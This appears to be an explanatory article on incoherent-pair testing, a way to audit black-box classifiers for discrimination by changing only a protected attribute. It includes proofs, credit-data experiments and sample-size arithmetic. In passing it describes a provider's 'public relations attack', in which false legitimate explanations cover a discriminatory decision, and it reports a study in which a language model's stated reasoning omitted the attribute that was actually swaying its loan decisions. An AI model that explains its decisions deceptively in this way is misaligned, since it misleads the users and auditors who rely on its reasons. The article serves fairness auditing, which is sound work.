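# Incoherent-pair testing: checking a black-box classifier for discrimination by changing only a protected attribute

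## What is an incoherent pair?

Incoherent-pair testing checks an automated decision system for discrimination. A tester sends the system two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, a feature such as sex, age or origin that should not affect the decision. If the two answers differ, she has found an incoherent pair. She does not need to see the program, the data that went into it or any explanation of its reasoning. People who apply for credit online, or who wonder why a website shows them a particular advertisement, seldom have any of these.

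The comparison predates its use on software. Associations that suspect a nightclub of turning people away because of their skin colour send several groups to its door, as similar as possible except in skin colour. If the bouncer lets one group in and refuses another, the conflicting decisions suggest discrimination and can help build a case for prosecution. In France the practice is known by the English word "testing" and is still in use. Toulouse7's *Discrimination, SOS Racisme dépose 8 plaintes* (2026) reports that SOS Racisme, an anti-racist association, filed eight criminal complaints in August 2026 after a national campaign of tests at private beaches and night venues.

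An earlier test by the same association reached France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, and the judges described it in the Cour de cassation's *Crim. 11 juin 2002* (2002). Members and sympathisers split into three groups. One consisted of a woman and two men of North African origin, and each of the others of a woman and a man of European origin. They presented themselves at the entrance of each club, and the people of North African origin did not get in. The match was imperfect, since one group had a second man, and a bouncer could have put his refusal down to that. The appeal court in Montpellier had voiced a broader doubt: the bouncers had treated the groups differently, but nothing established that race was the reason, because clubs habitually select their customers on commercial grounds. (The higher court overturned that judgment on a different point, the lower court's refusal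 to weigh evidence that it considered unfairly obtained.)

In December 2026 the European Court of Human Rights, ruling on a later French nightclub case, found that such tests are "an objective means of comparing similar situations" (*Discrimination at Entrance to Nightclub*, 2026). People at a door can only be similar, because they differ in height, manner and tone of voice, and the bouncer may react to any of these differences. This objection applies far less to a computer program that takes a list of values as its input, because a tester can change one value and hold all the others fixed.

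### The classifier and the tester

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "grant" and "refuse". The organisation that runs it, the provider, often keeps it on its own servers and lets others reach it only over a network. These outsiders have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read the labels returned, but cannot inspect the model, its code or its training data. The tester is whoever sends queries to judge the classifier, and may be a user, a group of users working together, a researcher or a regulator.

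Le Merrer and Trédan, two computer scientists at French public research institutions, introduced the term "incoherent pair" and the nightclub analogy in *The Bouncer Problem* (2019). The version they published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020 keeps the same definitions. They also took from computer security the assumption that the user does not trust the provider.

Their set-up starts by splitting the input. Every input x has two parts, written x = (x_l, x_d). The part x_l holds the legitimate features, on which the decision may depend; for a loan, the applicant's savings would be an obvious candidate. The part x_d holds the protected attributes, which the two authors call discriminatory features. Write C(x) for the label that the classifier C gives to x. A classifier is *legitimate* if changing the protected part never changes the label, whatever the legitimate part may be:

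C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d′) for every x_l and every pair of values x_d and x_d′.

An *incoherent pair* is a violation of this equation. Two inputs a = (a_l, a_d) and b = (b_l, b_d) form an incoherent pair for C if

a_l = b_l and C(a) ≠ C(b).

The second formula does not need to require that the protected attributes differ. C is a function, so identical inputs always receive the same label, and two inputs with the same legitimate features but different labels must differ in their protected attributes. This assumption fails if a service randomizes its answers or changes its model between two queries. It also follows directly from the definitions that a classifier is legitimate exactly when it has no incoherent pair.

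Whether a pair is incoherent depends on which features are assigned to x_l and which to x_d, and the mathematical definition does not determine that split. Le Merrer and Trédan allow any subset of the features to count as discriminatory, and describe it as "any feature set the malicious service provider does not want to explain". The law may forbid decisions based on those features, or the provider may have other reasons, such as guarding a business secret, avoiding bad press or keeping users from gaming the system. For the credit data in their experiments, they followed earlier researchers and treated age, sex, employment and foreigner status as discriminatory. Employment is a debatable choice, since many lenders would consider it a good reason to grant or refuse a loan. Moving it to x_l would change which pairs count as incoherent, even if the classifier stayed the same.

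### A worked example at the door

The two authors illustrate the definition with an invented door policy. It uses three features of a visitor: whether he wears a disguise, whether he wears pink socks and whether he is under 60. Age is the protected attribute, and the other two are legitimate. The policy is a small decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next step:

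- If the visitor wears a disguise, the next question is his age. Under 60, he enters; at 60 or over, the bouncer turns him away.
- If he wears no disguise, the next question is his socks. With pink socks he enters, and without them the bouncer turns him away.

Three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs. Each of the four combinations of disguise and socks occurs once with a younger visitor and once with an older one, so four pairs differ only in age.

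| Legitimate features | Under 60 | 60 or over | Incoherent pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise, pink socks | enter | bounce | yes |
| Disguise, no pink socks | enter | bounce | yes |
| No disguise, pink socks | enter | enter | no |
| No disguise, no pink socks | bounce | bounce | no |

Two of the four pairs are incoherent, so the incoherent-pair rate is 50%. The policy is therefore not legitimate with respect to age, although the other two pairs don't show it. An older visitor who never wears a disguise could bring a younger friend dressed in the same clothes to this club every week and never see the bouncer treat them differently.

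The 50% comes from counting each of the four pairs once. Other ways of drawing pairs give other rates for the same door. Suppose the tester enters exact ages and picks both at random between 18 and 100. There are 42 ages below 60 and 41 from 60 up, so the two ages fall on opposite sides of the limit about half the time (2 × 42/83 × 41/83 ≈ 0.50). If both visitors wear a disguise, a pair aged 49 and 62 reveals the rule, but a pair aged 30 and 49 does not. Only disguised pairs can conflict, so the rate drops to about 25%. If the tester instead copies the clothes of real customers, of whom perhaps one in a hundred wears a disguise, the rate drops below 1%.

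Le Merrer and Trédan give an even simpler example, a door that admits every man and refuses every woman. Any pair of a man and a woman is then incoherent. If visitors are drawn at random and both sexes are equally likely, on average only half the pairs will be a man and a woman. The rate of incoherent pairs is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how the pairs were drawn.

The table also shows why the choice of protected attribute matters. If socks are treated as the protected attribute and age as a legitimate one, the rate is again 50%. The two pairs without a disguise now conflict, because those with pink socks enter and others do not, while the two pairs with a disguise agree. Yet few people would call a dress code discrimination. The test detects that a decision depends on a feature, but the grounds for objecting to that dependence must come from elsewhere, such as the law.

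The definition also allows x_d to include more than one attribute. A tester may change age and sex together, which will catch a classifier that reacts to either of them. If such a pair produces a conflict, she would have to change the attributes one at a time to find out which change produced it.

### Why the term speaks of incoherence

Le Merrer and Trédan arrived at incoherent pairs while asking whether users can trust the reasons a remote service gives for its decisions. Facebook had added a button to its advertisements that told users why they were seeing them. Andreou and colleagues found these explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading, and suspected that a dishonest provider could use the gaps to hide its real criteria. A bouncer who refuses people for the colour of their skin is in the same position. Because this discrimination is illegal, he will not admit to it and will give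 some other reason that the visitor is likely to accept.

A provider could automate the lie with a method called a public relations attack. On receiving an input, the provider first computes its real, discriminatory decision. It then constructs a second classifier that ignores the protected attributes but gives the same label to this input. Finally, it sends the user the real decision with an explanation of the second classifier.

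In the hypothetical club example, this is easy to do. For a disguised visitor of 62, the provider deletes the question about age from the tree and connects "disguise" directly to the outcome that a person of 62 would have reached. The resulting policy considers only disguises and socks, and the provider tells the visitor that the club does not let in disguised people. For a disguised visitor of 49, the same procedure produces a policy that lets disguised people in, and the provider tells him so. Each man can confirm that he is wearing a disguise and that the explanation matches what happened to him, but neither explanation mentions age.

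Such substitute classifiers are also plentiful. The bouncer's eight possible inputs allow 2⁸ = 256 different policies, of which 2⁴ = 16 ignore age. Whatever the bouncer decides about one visitor, exactly 8 of these 16 agree with him, because each policy has an opposite among the 16 that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two matches his. The same argument works for any set of legitimate features, so a provider that needs an innocent explanation for a single decision can choose from half of all legitimate classifiers. A user who sends one query and reads one explanation cannot detect the substitution.

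Two visitors who compare notes can find a contradiction, which is the incoherence in the name. If one was told that the club refuses disguised people and the other that it admits them, no single policy contains both rules. In Le Merrer and Trédan's everyday example, a bouncer refuses you for your white shoes, but you then see somebody else walk in wearing white shoes, so the shoes were not the real reason. The contradiction depends on the labels excluding each other, as "enter" and "bounce" do. A recommendation service that suggests one film to you has not declined to suggest another, so the reasoning needs some change before it applies to such systems.

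The visitors do not need the bouncer's explanations. Two men in the same clothes got different answers, so his policy cannot be based on clothes alone, whatever he told them. The formal definition therefore uses only inputs and labels, and the two authors used no explanation software when they searched for incoherent pairs in a credit-risk model. This means a tester can apply the method to a service that gives no reasons, or one whose reasons she does not want to rely on.

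The 2020 article is not entirely consistent about whether incoherent-pair testing is a test for discrimination. Its main question is whether a user can decide, by sending queries, that a classifier relies on discriminatory features. In discussing related work, however, Le Merrer and Trédan wrote that they did not aim to spot discrimination, but to find the incoherent explanations a provider produces to cover it up. The definition still supports using the method to test for discrimination, since an incoherent pair exists only where the label depends on a protected attribute.

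### The same comparison in software testing

The comparison was in use before 2019, and Le Merrer and Trédan wrote that their split of the features was not new either. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, built the comparison into Themis, a program that generates tests for other software, under the name "causal discrimination". Their example is a bank's loan program that takes an applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested amount. By their definition, the program is fair with respect to race and age if any two applicants who differ only in those attributes get the same decision. They also left the choice of attributes to the person running the test, and noted that a program for recognising cats should discriminate between cats and dogs.

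The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which at least one change to the protected attributes would flip the label. It differs slightly from an incoherent-pair rate. In the door example with exact ages, the score is 50%, because for every disguised visitor some other age would have changed the outcome. A tester who draws both ages at random finds a conflict in only about 25% of her pairs. The two figures are equal when the protected attribute has only two values and every combination is counted once.

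## What does finding one pair prove, and what does finding none prove?

Suppose a tester finds two inputs, a and b, with the same legitimate features but different labels. If the classifier C were legitimate, changing the protected part from a_d to b_d could not change the label. So C is not legitimate, and its label depends on a protected attribute, at least for these two inputs. The argument requires no knowledge of how C works inside. Le Merrer and Trédan proved it as a separate proposition in their 2019 preprint but only assert it in the journal version.

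The converse takes slightly more work. Suppose that no incoherent pair exists anywhere in the input space. Pick any value of the protected part and call it r. Now define a second classifier, L, that receives only the legitimate features and answers as C would if the protected part were r:

L(x_l) = C(x_l, r).

Any input (x_l, x_d) has the same legitimate features as (x_l, r), and because no pair is incoherent, C gives both the same label. Hence C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, r) = L(x_l). The classifier L agrees with C on every input without receiving the protected attribute, so C is legitimate. For example, if a club's door policy had no incoherent pairs, the club could treat every visitor as a 30-year-old without changing any of its decisions.

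Both results concern only the program's labels, not its code. A program that reads and stores an applicant's sex is still legitimate by the definition if sex never affects its answer. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study the same kind of pair in *XAudit*, where they call it a "responsive pair". They prove that the property is "testable". Two classifiers that agree on every input either both have such pairs or both have none, so queries alone can in principle show whether a classifier has one. The classifier L may still put one group at a disadvantage through a proxy, such as a postcode correlated with origin.

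### Biased classifiers and biased decisions

Finding one pair proves that the classifier depends on a protected attribute for some applicants, though not necessarily for all. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a decision biased if some change to only the applicant's protected features would reverse it, and a classifier biased if at least one of its decisions is biased.

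In their example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the entrance exam, they are male, or they come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are the protected features. Nancy has good grades but failed the exam and does not come from a rich hometown, so the college refuses her. Scott differs from her only in sex and gets in. They form an incoherent pair, which proves that the classifier and both of these decisions are biased. But applicants with good grades who passed the exam always get in, and applicants with poor grades never do, whatever their sex or hometown. So a woman with poor grades cannot use Nancy and Scott to show that her refusal depended on her sex.

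Bob, another applicant to this college, shows how a tester can miss a biased decision. He has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. If she changes only his sex, he still gets in because of his hometown. If she changes only his hometown, he still gets in because he is a man. The college refuses him only when she changes both.

A tester who can search the whole input space does not need to change two protected attributes at once. If an incoherent pair differs in several protected attributes, she can change them one at a time to get from one input to the other. The two inputs have different labels, so the label must change at some step, and the inputs before and after that step form an incoherent pair that differs in only one attribute. Between Bob and Nancy, the label changes at the second step, from a woman from a rich hometown to a woman from elsewhere. A tester who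 only varies the profiles of real applicants may never reach that step.

### Why absence requires a full search

One incoherent pair proves that the classifier depends on the protected attribute, so a lucky tester needs only two queries. To prove that no such pair exists, she must query every input, unless she knows something more about the classifier. Suppose she has queried all but one and found no conflict. The last input shares its legitimate features with others she has already tried. The classifier is legitimate if this input gets the same label as they did, and has an incoherent pair if it doesn't. Her answers so far fit both cases. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that querying every input is enough, and described the result as "rather weakly positive".

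The number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible inputs:

| Yes-or-no features | Possible inputs |
|---|---|
| 3 (the invented door policy) | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 24 (as many as in Le Merrer and Trédan's credit data) | 16,777,216 |
| 893 (the most that researchers had observed for Facebook's advertisements) | about 10²⁶⁹ |

Real features often have more than two values, which increases the number of possible applicants. In the German Credit data that Le Merrer and Trédan used, the purpose of the loan has 11 codes, while savings, time in the present job, and a field that combines sex and marital status have five each, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets. These four attributes alone allow 1,375 combinations. Including ages from 18 to 100 raises the number to 114,125, and a choice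 of 1,000 loan amounts raises it to 114 million. If each of the other 14 attributes had only two values, there would be 1.9 trillion possible applicants, and a tester who sent 1,000 queries a second would need 59 years to try them all.

Incoherent pairs can also be extremely rare. A classifier with 24 yes-or-no features, one of them protected, has 8,388,608 pairs that differ only in that feature, and possibly only one of them is incoherent. A tester who tries a million different pairs at random has a 12% chance of finding it. The neural networks that Le Merrer and Trédan trained on credit data produced incoherent pairs far more often. Still, testing many pairs without finding an incoherent one can only support the claim that such pairs are rare.

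Proving that no pair exists can take far fewer queries if the tester knows the form of the classifier. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and chooses the label by whether the sum exceeds a threshold. It has responsive pairs for a feature exactly when that feature's weight is not zero. Suppose the provider returns a counterfactual explanation with each label, meaning the nearest input that would have received the other label. For a linear classifier, the shortest path to the other label changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the tester needs only one query to check whether the counterfactual changes the protected attribute. If it does, the classifier depends on the attribute. If it does not, the weight is zero and no pair exists. This works only if the classifier is linear and the explanation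 is truthful, and a tester with black-box access cannot check either condition.

### Four assumptions

The proofs rely on four assumptions, each of which can fail: C always gives the same answer to the same input, C does not change between the two queries, the tester controls everything the provider uses, and the two inputs match on all legitimate features.

Services built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often give different answers to the same input. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats of a prompt to gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs, even with the setting for deliberate randomness at zero. Labels should flip less often than this, because differently worded outputs can express the same decision. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes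 two causes. A server processes many users' requests together, which slightly affects the calculation for each one, and successive requests may run on different hardware. If the same borderline application can get both answers, a conflict between two applications that differ only in sex may be noise, so the tester has to repeat each query before drawing a conclusion.

Providers also change their models. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 commercial language-model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, spread over 29 of the services. Their method does not distinguish a new model from new software or hardware. At one provider, Fireworks, they counted 2.2 changes per service per year. Even at that rate, the chance of a change between two queries sent a minute apart is about four in a million, but it is about 12% for two users who compare decisions they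 received three weeks apart. A provider may also run several versions side by side, such as a lighter one at busy hours. As a precaution, a tester can send the first input again after the second. If it gets its original label again, a single change of model cannot explain the conflict.

Changing the model weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If the provider switches to a new model in April, a pair found in March is still proof about the March model, but even a complete search in March does not cover the new one. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises the same problem for compliance documents, which may describe a different model from the one customers are using.

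The provider may also use information that the tester does not control. An online form shows her some of the inputs, but the service might add her location, the time of day or her history as a customer. If h stands for these hidden inputs, the label is C(x_l, x_d, h). If h changed between two queries, it may have caused the conflict. If h stayed the same, it can still hide a dependence on the protected attribute. For example, a bank that knows from an existing account that the applicant is a woman can ignore the box she ticks on the form, and changing the box will never produce a pair. Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge that people who use social networks constantly generate data that providers turn into new features, and that providers do not want to publish a complete list. The tester's identity may also be a hidden input, in which case her results hold only for the answers that testers get.

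Finally, two inputs that seem to differ only in the protected attribute may differ in other ways too. In the German Credit data, the field for sex also records marital status. One code covers married and widowed men, and another covers married, separated and divorced women. If a tester switches from one to the other and the label changes, she cannot tell whether sex or marital status was the cause. The codes may also be wrong. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, the widely used original "suffers from severe errors in the coding information". A tester may therefore prove that the classifier reacts to a code without knowing what the code stands for.

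Some features also constrain each other. If a tester changes a 45-year-old applicant with more than seven years in his present job into a 19-year-old, she has described somebody who can hardly exist. If the classifier treats the two differently, that still proves it depends on age, although the dependence might not affect any real applicant. If she shortens his time in the job to make him plausible, the two inputs no longer differ only in age.

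Matching is even harder when the input is free text. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write pairs of job, loan and university applications that were meant to differ in only one respect, such as the applicant's religion. A second language model then looked for unintended differences, and this check removed 42% of the attributes they had planned to test. They warn that some flawed pairs may have passed this check.

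### Why one explanation cannot rule out discrimination

A user who has received one decision and one reason for it has weaker evidence than any tester with a pair. Half of all legitimate classifiers fit any single decision, as in the door policy example, so a provider could give a false reason that sounds legitimate. No method can therefore decide from one query, with its label and explanation, whether a classifier is discriminatory, which Le Merrer and Trédan state as an impossibility result.

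A large number of decisions is not enough to prove discrimination. A legitimate rule may be any function of the legitimate features, so some legitimate rule fits any set of observed decisions unless the set contains an incoherent pair, in which the same legitimate features received two different labels. A thousand refused applicants may have good statistical reasons to suspect discrimination, but if no two people in their records match on every legitimate feature, they cannot prove it from the labels alone.

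Users might instead pool their explanations and check them against each other's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data this takes. In their model, an explanation is a simple rule plus a region of similar cases where the rule should hold. To check it, users need other people whose cases fall in that region, and the number of cases they must collect is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population the region covers. In a mathematical example with d features, they prove that an explanation based on a linear rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 24 features, that is one person in 94 billion, so probably nobody alive could contradict the explanation.

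They conclude that groups of users without further access can never verify explanations of this kind in complex settings. However, their users receive cases at random and cannot choose them. A tester who writes her own inputs can choose the second one to suit the test, so the result does not apply to incoherent-pair testing. Yadav and colleagues also found that explanations are sometimes not worth using when the provider may be lying, because verifying one common type takes more queries than testing random pairs and ignoring the explanations.

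A truthful explanation of a decision can reveal that a classifier depends on a protected attribute, but an explanation that mentions only legitimate features can't rule this out. In Darwiche and Hirth's college admissions example, Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her grades and exam result guarantee her admission, and so do her grades and hometown. The college can truthfully tell her that she got in because of her grades and exam result. The decision to admit her isn't biased, since anyone with the same grades and exam result gets in. But the classifier is still biased, because it refuses Nancy and admits Scott. If the college had given her grades and hometown as the reason, which would also be true, Lisa would have had proof of this bias. A reason in Darwiche and Hirth's sense contains nothing superfluous, so good grades without the rich hometown would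 not have guaranteed admission.

### Does a pair prove that the provider lied?

Le Merrer and Trédan draw a stronger conclusion from incoherent pairs than their proof supports. They call such a pair "a powerful proof of PR attack" (public relations attack) and write that only the decisions of a provider that uses this attack can contain such pairs. But their supporting formula shows only that a classifier with an incoherent pair is not legitimate, and its proof uses just inputs and labels. To conclude that the provider is deceptive, one has to assume that every provider that uses a protected attribute conceals it.

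A car-hire firm that refuses drivers under 25 and says so on its booking page will produce an incoherent pair whenever a tester changes only the driver's age from 24 to 25. The pair proves that the decision depends on age, which the firm has already disclosed.

Whether a pair shows deception depends on what the provider told the user. Suppose the provider explained its decision on input a by legitimate features alone, and claimed that anyone with those features would get the same label. If b has all of those features but got the other label, the explanation is false. One such explanation is enough, but it must be about an input in the pair. For example, the pair of Nancy and Scott does not refute what the college told Lisa. A pair also does not refute a reason that the provider never presented as complete, such as "your savings were too low", which allows for other criteria.

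Arcuschin and colleagues test separately whether an attribute changes a language model's decisions and whether the reasoning the model writes before its answer cites that attribute. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a factor. In one pair, the model's reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. They report that religion also had a significant effect in the six other models they tested, but the written reasoning cited it too often to count as an omission. (They count a remark that religion is irrelevant as citing it.) They do not claim that the omissions in Claude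 Sonnet 4's reasoning were deliberate. An explanation can be wrong because the system that produces it is inaccurate, so showing that a provider meant to deceive requires evidence beyond the pair and the explanation.

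## How many pairs does a user have to try?

One incoherent pair proves that a classifier depends on a protected attribute, but a tester first has to find one. The rarer such pairs are among the ones she tries, the longer this is likely to take. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how common they are on credit-risk models they trained themselves, and used the result to estimate how many pairs the user of a remote service would need to try.

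### The German Credit experiment

The data describe 1,000 people who borrowed from a German bank, each marked as a good or a bad credit risk. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) lists 20 attributes and includes an all-numeric version with extra columns, which may be why Le Merrer and Trédan count 24 features. They trained 30 small neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights. Each network had one layer of 23 units between the inputs and a single output. After 100 passes through the training data, the networks classified an average of 76.97% of the validation profiles correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.92 points. This is a modest result, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers are good risks, so a program that always predicted "good" would be right about 70% of the time.

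The networks were trained on all the features, including the four protected ones, and no discrimination was built into them. Two methods were then used to look for incoherent pairs.

In scenario A, a user enters an arbitrary value in one protected field. For each network, Le Merrer and Trédan set aside 50 people whose data it had not seen in training. They picked one of these people and one of the four protected features at random, then replaced that feature's value with a random one from its range, such as an age between 18 and 100. They did this 500 times per network, for 15,000 altered profiles in total. The label changed in 8.09% of cases, with a standard deviation of 4.08 points.

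Scenario B uses only values that real borrowers had. Each of 50 profiles receives the protected features of each of the other 49 in turn, which gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 altered profiles per network. The experiment does this for each feature separately and then for all four together. Its code repository, Le Merrer's *bouncer problem*, also includes the results of one example run.

| Feature replaced | Average rate, 30 networks | Standard deviation (points) | Example run |
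|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 1.48 | 0.82% |
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 0.51 | 0.24% |
| Age | 1.40% | 1.65 | 0.86% |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 2.17 | 0.49% |
| All four | 4.25% | 3.13 | 2.61% |

Scenario A also changes one feature at a time, so its rate is best compared with the average of scenario B's four single-feature rates, 1.45%. Random values produced incoherent pairs more than five times as often. One likely reason is that a network's training data includes few people aged 97, if any, so its outputs for them may be erratic. Another is that a random draw changes the foreigner field half the time, whereas a swap between two real borrowers rarely does. Le Merrer and Trédan warn that a provider may recognise such artificial profiles.

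Replacing all four features at once finds almost three times as many label flips per query as replacing one. The rate is still lower than the sum of the four separate rates, 5.80%, because some borrowers' labels would flip in response to more than one of the single changes, and two changes can cancel each other out. In the example run, the rate for all four together was instead higher, at 2.61%, than the sum of the separate rates, 2.41%. Some labels therefore changed only when several features changed at once, as happened to Bob in the college admissions example.

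The 30 networks differed widely, although they had the same design and were trained on the same dataset. For age and sex/status, the standard deviation is larger than the average. The example run is below average on all five rates, and its rate for foreigner status is less than a quarter of the average, yet all five are within one standard deviation of their averages. One model's rate is therefore a poor predictor of another's, even at the same bank.

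Before explaining the swaps, Le Merrer's description of the code confusingly says that the program compares the original model's predictions with those of a second model trained without the protected features. A disagreement between two models is not an incoherent pair. The published article describes only comparisons within one model, and I have followed it here.

### Swaps that change nothing

Two borrowers often have the same value in a field, and when they do, swapping it changes nothing. The code still counts these swaps as tested pairs. In the example run, the rates are 64, 20, 6, 21 and 12, each divided by the full 2,450 swaps regardless of feature.

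This greatly lowers the rate for an attribute that few people have. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used to study discrimination by software, fewer than 5% of the borrowers have the rarer value for foreigner status. Two borrowers drawn at random therefore differ in it less than 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), so more than 90% of swaps leave it unchanged. If the test profiles were typical of the dataset, the published 2.27% means that the label changed in at least 24% of the swaps that altered the field. The published rate for foreigner status is only slightly higher than the rate for employment, which has five codes and probably changes in most swaps.

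Different swaps can also produce the same pair. Foreigner status has only two values, so each of the 50 borrowers can form only one pair that differs in it, and the 2,450 swaps contain at most 50 distinct pairs. Suppose that two of the 50 borrowers in the example run had the rarer value. Then each of the other 48 received it twice, and the 12 label changes came from six people, each counted twice. A tester who changed the field once for each borrower would have needed only 50 altered profiles to find the same six people, and her rate would have been 12% instead of 0.49%.

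A tester who wants to find an incoherent pair quickly should check that each change actually alters the protected attribute, and move on to a new applicant after trying the values that interest her. A user who varies only her own application may learn nothing about how the classifier treats other applicants.

### What the sex and foreigner codes mean

The errors in the dataset's documentation affect two of the four features. The original code table assigns each personal-status code to a single sex. In 2019 Grömping published a corrected table, in which single men share a code with women who are married, separated or divorced. Swapping a single man for a married woman therefore leaves the network's input unchanged, while swapping a single man for a married man can change it. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, nobody can recover sex from this field.

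The 0.27% rate therefore measures how the networks react to a code, and nobody can tell how they react to sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* advises that experiments claiming to extract sex from these data "should be considered noisy at best". Researchers have continued to run such experiments. For example, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) lists sex, with the values male and female, among the protected variables in German Credit.

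The original table swapped the two codes for foreigner status, so nearly all the borrowers appeared to be foreign workers. The mistake does not affect the 2.27%, because whether a pair is incoherent does not depend on which member is the foreigner. It would reverse any claim about which group the networks favoured.

According to the corrected documentation, the profiles come from loans made between 1973 and 1975. The sample includes only applicants the bank approved, and bad payers are heavily overrepresented. The experiment shows how to measure an incoherent-pair rate, but its numbers should not be applied to a present-day lender.

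### From a rate to a number of pairs

Suppose that a share p of the pairs a tester might draw are incoherent, and that she draws each pair independently. The chance that one pair shows no conflict is 1 − p, and the chance that n pairs in a row show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If she accepts a 1% risk of missing the discrimination, she needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

The inequality changes direction in the second step because ln(1 − p) is negative. For p = 4.25% the formula gives 106.04, so she needs 107 pairs. When p is small, n is roughly 4.6/p. She will usually succeed sooner, since finding the first incoherent pair takes 1/p tries on average, or about 24 pairs at 4.25% and 370 at 0.27%.

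Le Merrer and Trédan report larger numbers but give no formula. They specify 99% confidence, which they explain as a less than 1% chance of judging a discriminating classifier non-discriminating.

| Feature | Rate | Formula, 99% | Formula, 99.9% | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 | 490 |
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 | 368 |
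| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 | 160 |

Three of the five printed numbers are exactly what the formula gives for 99.9% confidence. The other two, for employment and age, are also the 99.9% numbers, but they are swapped. The authors probably calculated for 99.9% confidence and mixed up the two labels. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the same five numbers appear without comment in both the preprint and the journal article. If it is right, a user who accepts 99% confidence needs about a third fewer pairs than the list gives once the labels are corrected.

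More seriously, the formula treats p as a single known number. The published rates are averages over 30 networks, while a user tests one network and does not know its rate. When rates differ between networks, the user needs more pairs than the formula gives. (This variation could in principle have inflated the printed numbers too, but it would hardly have produced five exact matches.) Suppose half the networks had a foreigner rate of 0.10% and the other half 4.44%, which reproduces the published average and standard deviation. A user who tries 201 pairs on a network with the lower rate has an 82% chance of finding nothing. The overall risk of missing the discrimination is then 41% instead of the intended 1%, and reducing it to 1% would take about 3,900 pairs.

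A tester who doesn't know p can use the formula in reverse. If n pairs produce no conflict, she can rule out, with 99% confidence, any rate above 1 − 0.01^(1/n). This limit is 4.2% for 107 pairs and 0.46% for 1,000. It applies only to pairs drawn the same way. If she tested one pair for each of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and found no conflict, a lender with 100,000 applicants might still have about 460 whose decisions would flip if the protected attribute changed.

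### When the same input gets different answers

So far every conflict has counted as real, but a service that gives varying answers to the same input, a common problem in studies of language models, can produce conflicts by chance. Suppose that, for any input, a service gives its usual label 95% of the time and the other label 5% of the time. Two identical queries get different labels when exactly one of them receives the less common label, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. That is more than twice the rate that Le Merrer and Trédan found when they replaced all four features. A tester who sent 107 pairs to such a service would see about ten conflicts even if it ignored every protected attribute.

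She therefore needs a baseline. Besides the pairs that differ in a protected attribute, she sends pairs of identical inputs and compares how often each kind conflicts. Suppose that changing the attributes alters the usual label for 4.25% of applicants. Their two labels will conflict 90.5% of the time, since noise sometimes hides the difference. For the remaining 95.75% of applicants, noise alone produces a conflict 9.5% of the time. The overall conflict rate is

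0.0425 × 0.905 + 0.9575 × 0.095 ≈ 12.9%.

The tester now has to distinguish 12.9% from 9.5%. She needs about 1,300 pairs of each kind, or more than 5,000 queries, for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Without noise, 107 pairs, or 214 queries, would have been enough.

She can also send each input several times and take the majority label. With three repeats, two identical inputs still get different majority labels 1.4% of the time. With five repeats this falls to 0.23%, but each pair then takes ten queries. Even then, false conflicts would be nearly as common as the conflicts the experiment found for sex/status.

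Real services are unlikely to be equally noisy for everyone. Suppose one applicant in ten is borderline and gets each label half the time, while each of the other nine always gets the same answer. Each applicant's less common answer still makes up 5% of all answers on average, but identical queries now differ only 5% of the time, and only for the borderline applicants. Taking a majority doesn't help with these applicants, because both labels are equally likely. They are also the ones for whom a slight preference for one sex could decide the result. The baseline should therefore use the same applications as the test, since using a few clear-cut ones would make the service look more consistent than it is.

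### Which way the conflicts go

When a service is noisy, a tester can learn more from the direction of the conflicts than from their number. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the direction. Suppose a tester sends each of 200 loan applications twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. The two labels agree in 180 pairs. Only the man gets the loan in 15 pairs, and only the woman does in 5.

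If sex made no difference, both versions of an application would have the same chance of approval, so a conflict would be as likely to favour the woman as the man. The 20 conflicts would behave like 20 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of tosses, 21,700 (2.07%) contain 15 or more heads. An equally large surplus in favour of women would have been equally unlikely, so the tester doubles this figure and gets a p-value of about 0.041. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so she can reject the hypothesis that sex made no difference.

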